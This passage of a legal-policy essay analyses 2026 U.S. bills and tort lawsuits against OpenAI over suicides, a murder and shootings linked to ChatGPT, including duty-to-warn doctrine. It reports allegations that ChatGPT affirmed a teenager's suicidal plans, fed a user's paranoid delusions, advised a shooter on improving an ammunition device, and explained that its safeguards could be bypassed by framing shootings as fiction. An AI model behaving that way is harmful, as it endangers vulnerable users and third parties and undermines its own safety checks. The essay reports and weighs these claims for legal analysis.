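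In July, Obernolte introduced a related bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors. It would replace differing state rules with one national standard on audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026) reports that members of both houses had introduced dozens of AI bills by September. By early December, none of those bills had put the White House's recommendation on third-party misuse into law.

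Other officials want to increase developers' liability. A House Democrat has circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, wants heavy fines, payments to victims and court-appointed monitors for companies whose chatbots play a role in crimes (Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*). The White House would forbid almost exactly what Uthmeier wants, so the dispute does not follow party lines very closely.

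The November 2026 elections make a broad liability shield less likely. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027, when all unfinished bills from the current Congress expire. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to keep differing but thinks the election result could lead to a federal standard.

President Trump can veto a bill that makes developers liable, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both houses. Democrats can refuse to pass a bill that shields developers from liability. The most likely law is therefore a bargain in which large developers accept federal audits and states give up some of their own safety rules. For victims of misuse, it would matter most whether that law included a clause like Blackburn's that preserved the common law.

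## Lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots, 2025 to 2026

While legislators debated new rules, families sued OpenAI under existing law over suicides, a murder and two mass shootings. Because people died, the rule on purely financial loss that defeats the pensioner's negligence claim does not apply. The families still have to show that OpenAI owed the person who died a duty of care and that its carelessness, not only someone else's decision, caused the death. Most of what the public knows about the chatbot conversations comes from complaints and press reports, and no jury has tested it.

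### *Raine* and the misuse defence

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in state court in San Francisco that August. *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) lists seven claims, including wrongful death, design defect and failure to warn. Courthouse News reported the parents' allegation that ChatGPT at first helped Adam with homework but became a "suicide coach" that affirmed his despair and helped him plan his death. They say ChatGPT was working as designed, because OpenAI had built it to validate whatever a user expressed.

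In its answer that November, OpenAI said that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to his death. Its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and prohibited all users from bypassing its safeguards or seeking help to harm themselves. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had thought about suicide for years before using it.

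Under California's standard jury instruction, misuse is a complete defence only if the maker proves that the misuse was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. It is not extraordinary for an unhappy teenager to talk to a chatbot about suicide, and OpenAI had written a rule against it, which suggests the company foresaw it. The parents also allege that ChatGPT told Adam it could discuss suicide methods if he wanted them for a story. If they prove this, OpenAI would struggle to argue that he was a sophisticated attacker.

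But misuse can reduce the damages. California juries compare the user's fault with the maker's, even under strict liability, so any share of fault they assigned to Adam would reduce his parents' award by the same proportion. OpenAI can't make this argument against the family of someone who never used ChatGPT.

California also has an older rule about suicide, from *Tate v. Canonica* (1960). A careless defendant is ordinarily not liable if the person could still control the decision to die, but a defendant who meant to cause serious distress can be liable if the distress was a substantial factor in the death. That may be one reason the parents moved from alleging recklessness to alleging intentional misconduct in *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*. They allege that OpenAI deliberately relaxed its rules on conversations about self-harm, but it could have done so without intending to distress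 anyone.

### The Soelberg case

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Connecticut, and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI and its investor Microsoft in December, alleging that ChatGPT had agreed for months with Soelberg's delusions, including that his mother's printer was spying on him and that she had tried to poison him through his car's air vents.

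The superseding cause defence is weaker than usual here because nobody alleges that Soelberg set out to use ChatGPT for a crime, and the estate says ChatGPT helped give him a motive. The estate can also point out that OpenAI withdrew an update to the same model, GPT-4o, in April 2025 for being too agreeable, which suggests that OpenAI knew about the problem and could do something about it.

Factual cause will be harder to prove. People had paranoid delusions long before chatbots existed, so the estate has to show that Adams would probably have lived if ChatGPT had questioned her son's beliefs.

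### *Joshi v. OpenAI*

A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of them, Tiru Chabba, sued OpenAI in federal court in Florida in May 2026. She alleges that ChatGPT told the gunman, Phoenix Ikner, how particular guns worked, when the student union was crowded, and what kinds of mass shooting attract attention. Her claims are negligence, battery, defective design, failure to warn, and wrongful death.

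Joshi says ChatGPT should have stopped answering and alerted a person who could call the police. Her complaint includes some facts that help OpenAI. Ikner also talked to ChatGPT about homework, dating and loneliness, and it advised him to see a therapist and twice directed him to a suicide hotline.

In *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting*, Brown argues that ChatGPT's answers were neutral information. People ask when a campus is busy or how a gun works for many innocent reasons, and Ikner may have asked his questions in separate sessions that ChatGPT could not connect. Brown adds that Ikner could have found the same information with an internet search. OpenAI's spokesperson likewise said that the answers were factual, widely available and did not encourage anything illegal.

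The point about internet searches is strongest on factual causation. If Ikner would have found the busy hours elsewhere within a minute, ChatGPT's answer probably did not change when he attacked or whom he killed. The point about innocent questions is less persuasive, because questions that are harmless individually can be alarming together. A careful developer might answer any one of them but stop when a user asks them all in an afternoon. The evidence would have to establish whether Ikner did anything like this.

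In September 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, it argued that it could not have known what Ikner planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. In October, Law360 reported, Joshi replied that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI either.

The free speech defence fits her claim that ChatGPT should have refused to answer better than her claim that OpenAI should have called the police. Only a ruling for her on the first claim would restrict what ChatGPT may write, although a ruling on the second might make users more careful about what they type. The battery claim looks weakest, because it seems to require something like the conscious participation that the plaintiffs in *Taamneh* could not show.

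### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

OpenAI accepts part of what the families allege. It banned Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025 but did not tell the police, and she opened another. Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted police, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

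The two sides disagree about what OpenAI's staff concluded before the ban. Edelson PC (2026), a law firm representing plaintiffs in several of these cases, says OpenAI's software had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". Complaints described in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) allege that an investigations team then found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. They allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled the investigators. OpenAI says it learned about the second account only after the shooting.

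OpenAI said soon after the attack that the first account had not met its standard for contacting the police, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious harm. That could be true even if a reviewer believed the threat, since the reviewer might not have expected an attack soon. A jury might then have to decide whether it was reasonable to wait for signs that an attack was imminent.

Thirty more plaintiffs sued OpenAI in September, bringing the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)). The province then filed its own lawsuit in San Francisco, alleging negligence and an unsafe design (TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)).

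Unlike the families, British Columbia would have to show that its losses differ from those in *City of Flagstaff v. Atchison, Topeka & Santa Fe Railway* (1983) or that another rule applies. In that case, the Ninth Circuit held that an Arizona city could not recover what it had spent on an evacuation after a rail accident, because taxpayers normally bear the cost of emergency services.

OpenAI has asked the federal court in California to dismiss the victims' lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting so that courts in British Columbia can hear them. It argues that the shooting raises questions about the province's police, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). OpenAI might also blame these institutions at a trial.

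Where the cases are heard matters a great deal to the families. British Columbia's wrongful death law mainly compensates relatives for lost financial support, which usually amounts to very little when a child dies, while California's also covers the loss of companionship. A California court could still decide to apply British Columbia's law. Courts in British Columbia also can't treat an apology as evidence of fault, so Altman's letter would help the families less there.

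The province itself chose to sue in California, which weakens OpenAI's argument for moving the cases. OpenAI is also resisting a provincial investigation. In October it asked a British Columbia court to review the privacy commissioner's order for documents (The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026)).

In the latest ruling, on December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered most of Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT to be released on December 8. OpenAI had wanted to keep them sealed, but Corley found that it had not given specific, compelling reasons, and noted that neither the Canadian police nor the province had asked for secrecy. Conversations about making weapons and explosives will stay sealed for now.

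In her order, Corley called ChatGPT's responses to someone who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems "a central issue", so the cases are about what the chatbot wrote as well as OpenAI's silence. The order does not decide whether OpenAI was at fault, and the motions to dismiss still appear to be pending.

*Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT had praised an ammunition device Van Rootselaar made and later advised her on improving it. The magazine also reported that ChatGPT had explained how to get past its safeguards by describing shootings as fiction. If the released conversations confirm this, OpenAI will find it hard to blame a clever jailbreak.

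### Whether a developer resembles a therapist

The California Supreme Court explained in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021) that a defendant that makes someone's position worse ordinarily owes that person reasonable care. A defendant that only fails to protect someone from a third person usually owes nothing, unless it has a special relationship with the victim or the third person. A company whose chatbot gives a future killer useful advice about ammunition has made the victims' position worse, so it ordinarily owes them reasonable care. Failing to call the police is only a failure to protect, so the Tumbler Ridge families must show a special relationship for that part of their case.

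The best-known example is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and two months later Poddar killed her.

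The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient is seriously dangerous must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the facts, the therapist might have to warn the victim, tell the police or take some other step. The court based the duty on the therapist's relationship with the patient, so it applied even though the therapist had never met Tarasoff.

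A chatbot developer resembles a therapist in some ways. Users tell chatbots things they would tell few people, and the developer can read the conversation and close the account. But the developer has not agreed to treat anyone, and a safety reviewer who reads flagged messages has no clinical training and never meets the user.

*Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) is a useful precedent for OpenAI. A young man killed himself after receiving counselling from pastors at his church, and his parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist. The California Supreme Court refused to impose that duty on counsellors who were not therapists. If pastors who knew the man personally had no special relationship with him, a software company probably has none with its millions of users.

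The families could argue instead that OpenAI took on the duty when it set up a team to review dangerous accounts. They would normally have to show that the company increased the danger or that someone relied on its help. The people of Tumbler Ridge did not know about the review, so they could not have relied on it.

Joshi's case is harder still, because a Florida appeals court declined in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991) to adopt the *Tarasoff* rule even for psychiatrists. The state legislature has since required psychiatrists to report some specific threats to the police, but that statute does not cover software companies. Joshi's claims about ChatGPT's answers do not depend on *Tarasoff* and look more promising than her claim that OpenAI should have warned someone.

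### One dangerous user, or some dangerous users

Justice Stanley Mosk agreed with the result in *Tarasoff* because the therapists had predicted violence. He would not have made therapists liable for failing to predict it, because he doubted that their profession had reliable standards for doing so. The lawsuits against OpenAI differ from one another in the same way, though all of them rest on allegations.

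| Lawsuit | What OpenAI allegedly knew | Who was in danger | What it allegedly did |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Joshi* | Its software had answered questions that suggested an attack when taken together | People on a campus | Kept answering |
| Tumbler Ridge | Staff considered one user a credible threat | "Real people" | Closed the account but did not tell police |
| *Doe* | Staff had reviewed the account, and a victim had complained | People named in the chats | Restored the account |

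The *Doe* lawsuit is about stalking, not a death, but it makes the most detailed allegations about what OpenAI knew. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI had deactivated a man's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. A safety team reviewed the account the next day and restored it, although one conversation was titled "Violence list expansion". The woman he was stalking later complained to OpenAI. She alleges that the company called her complaint "extremely serious and troubling" and took no further action.

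Under California law, a duty to warn can depend on whether a threat identified a victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighbourhood. He killed a child within a day. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn anyone, because he had not identified a victim and a general warning would have done little good.

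OpenAI could rely on *Thompson* if Van Rootselaar had not named her targets. The families could answer that the police can visit someone whose name they have, even if they do not know whom she wants to attack.

A developer that knows only that some of its users are dangerous does not know whom to report. That knowledge can still make weak safeguards negligent, just as a shopping centre may need guards without knowing who will commit the next robbery. Joshi's argument about ChatGPT's answers relies on this general knowledge. Her argument about a warning requires the developer to have known about Ikner himself, and perhaps only software had read his messages. The judge in *Bouck* did not let Meta plead ignorance on the ground that it had left the checking to a program, but few courts have considered the point.

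### The killer's choice

OpenAI can argue in all the homicide cases that the killer's decision was a superseding cause. This defence is harder to make in the Tumbler Ridge cases because OpenAI's own staff allegedly concluded that Van Rootselaar might shoot people. If they did, the company cannot easily say that a shooting was unforeseeable.

The families will find factual cause harder to prove. Van Rootselaar attacked about eight months after the ban, so they must show that a report in June 2025 would probably have led the police or doctors to take action that still made a difference in February. They might do better by arguing that OpenAI should have recognised her and banned her second account too, since that would at least have denied her any advice ChatGPT gave her after the first ban.

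In *Joshi*, OpenAI can cite the November ruling on the Buffalo shooting, in which the court sided with the platforms on foreseeability. A Florida court does not have to follow that ruling, and Joshi can point out that ChatGPT answered one man's questions, while the platforms showed similar posts to millions of people. But by her account, Ikner did not state a plan in his questions.

OpenAI could face unusually heavy liability under Florida law if a jury found it negligent. The state normally applies several liability, meaning each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault. But in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), a case over a shooting in a Walmart car park, the state's supreme court held that a business could not reduce its share by blaming the gunman its security should have stopped. Florida changed that rule for property owners in 2023, but not expressly for anyone else.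 If the old rule still applies to OpenAI, the company might have to pay for the whole loss.

California law is more favorable to a negligent defendant, because jurors can assign part of the fault to the killer and each defendant pays only its own share of damages for losses such as companionship. The families might never collect the share assigned to Van Rootselaar, who is dead.

### Reporting users to the police

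Even an accurate warning system would produce many false alarms, because very few users are planning to kill anyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has 500 million users and that 50 of them will carry out a serious attack this year. Suppose also that the software flags 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags one in 10,000 other users.

Attackers flagged: 50 × 0.9 = 45

Other users flagged: 500,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 50,000 (approximately)

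If the company reported everyone its software flagged, the police would receive about 1,100 false alarms for every real attacker. If human reviewers first cleared 99% of the harmless users and mistakenly cleared 10% of the attackers, the company would report about 500 harmless users and 40 attackers, or roughly 12 false alarms per attacker. The police could probably investigate that many, but a visit from armed officers is serious for an innocent person.

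These numbers support a narrow duty that begins only when a human reviewer concludes that a particular user is a credible threat. Brown mainly objects to a broader duty. She fears that companies facing liability would report anyone who asked about guns, mental health or historical violence, and that users would move to foreign chatbots whose operators ignore American police.

Justice William Clark made a similar objection in his *Tarasoff* dissent, predicting that patients would stop confiding in therapists and that violence would increase as a result. The economist Griffin Edwards provided some evidence for this in *Doing Their Duty* (2014), which found that state laws requiring therapists to warn of dangerous patients raised homicides by about 5%.

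That finding may not apply to chatbots. Therapy is meant to make patients less dangerous, so patients who leave lose that benefit, while a killer who stops using a chatbot may lose only help with his plans. However, Ikner's chatbot allegedly also told him to find a therapist, and some troubled users may not hear that advice from anyone else.

The Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law, may also limit reporting. It restricts when some online services can disclose users' messages, but lets them tell the authorities about an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury if they believe in good faith that the matter cannot wait. If the act covers ChatGPT, OpenAI might have had trouble reporting a threat that was credible but not imminent. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT, which weakens that excuse, although she was deciding only whether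 to unseal the conversations.

Congress already requires online services to report child sexual abuse material when they find it, but not to search for it. That duty could serve as a model for reporting threats, although a similar rule would give companies a reason not to look for them, as do other rules that apply only to what a company knows. A legislature could reduce that problem by requiring large developers to review the most serious flags and protecting them from lawsuits over reasonable decisions made in good faith.

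OpenAI has since promised to get better at detecting banned users who return and to set up procedures for referring threats to the police, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). Unlike a statute, such a promise leaves the company free to change its standard later.

### The states' lawsuits

State attorneys general can avoid many of these difficulties by suing over what OpenAI told the public. Florida sued in June 2026 and eight other states followed on October 14, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The eight allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, even though the chatbot encouraged delusions and either assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young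 users.

Texas has separately sued OpenAI and Altman under its consumer protection laws. The state alleges that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

A state that proves deception does not have to show that OpenAI owed a duty to a particular stranger, or that a warning would have stopped a particular killer. New Mexico won its case against Meta by proving deception. Deception claims suit harm to users better than misuse, though, because people like Tiru Chabba did not rely on anything OpenAI had said about its product.

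Penalties also go to the state, not the families. The families may gain more from the documents the states obtain, which could show what OpenAI's staff knew about dangerous users and when.
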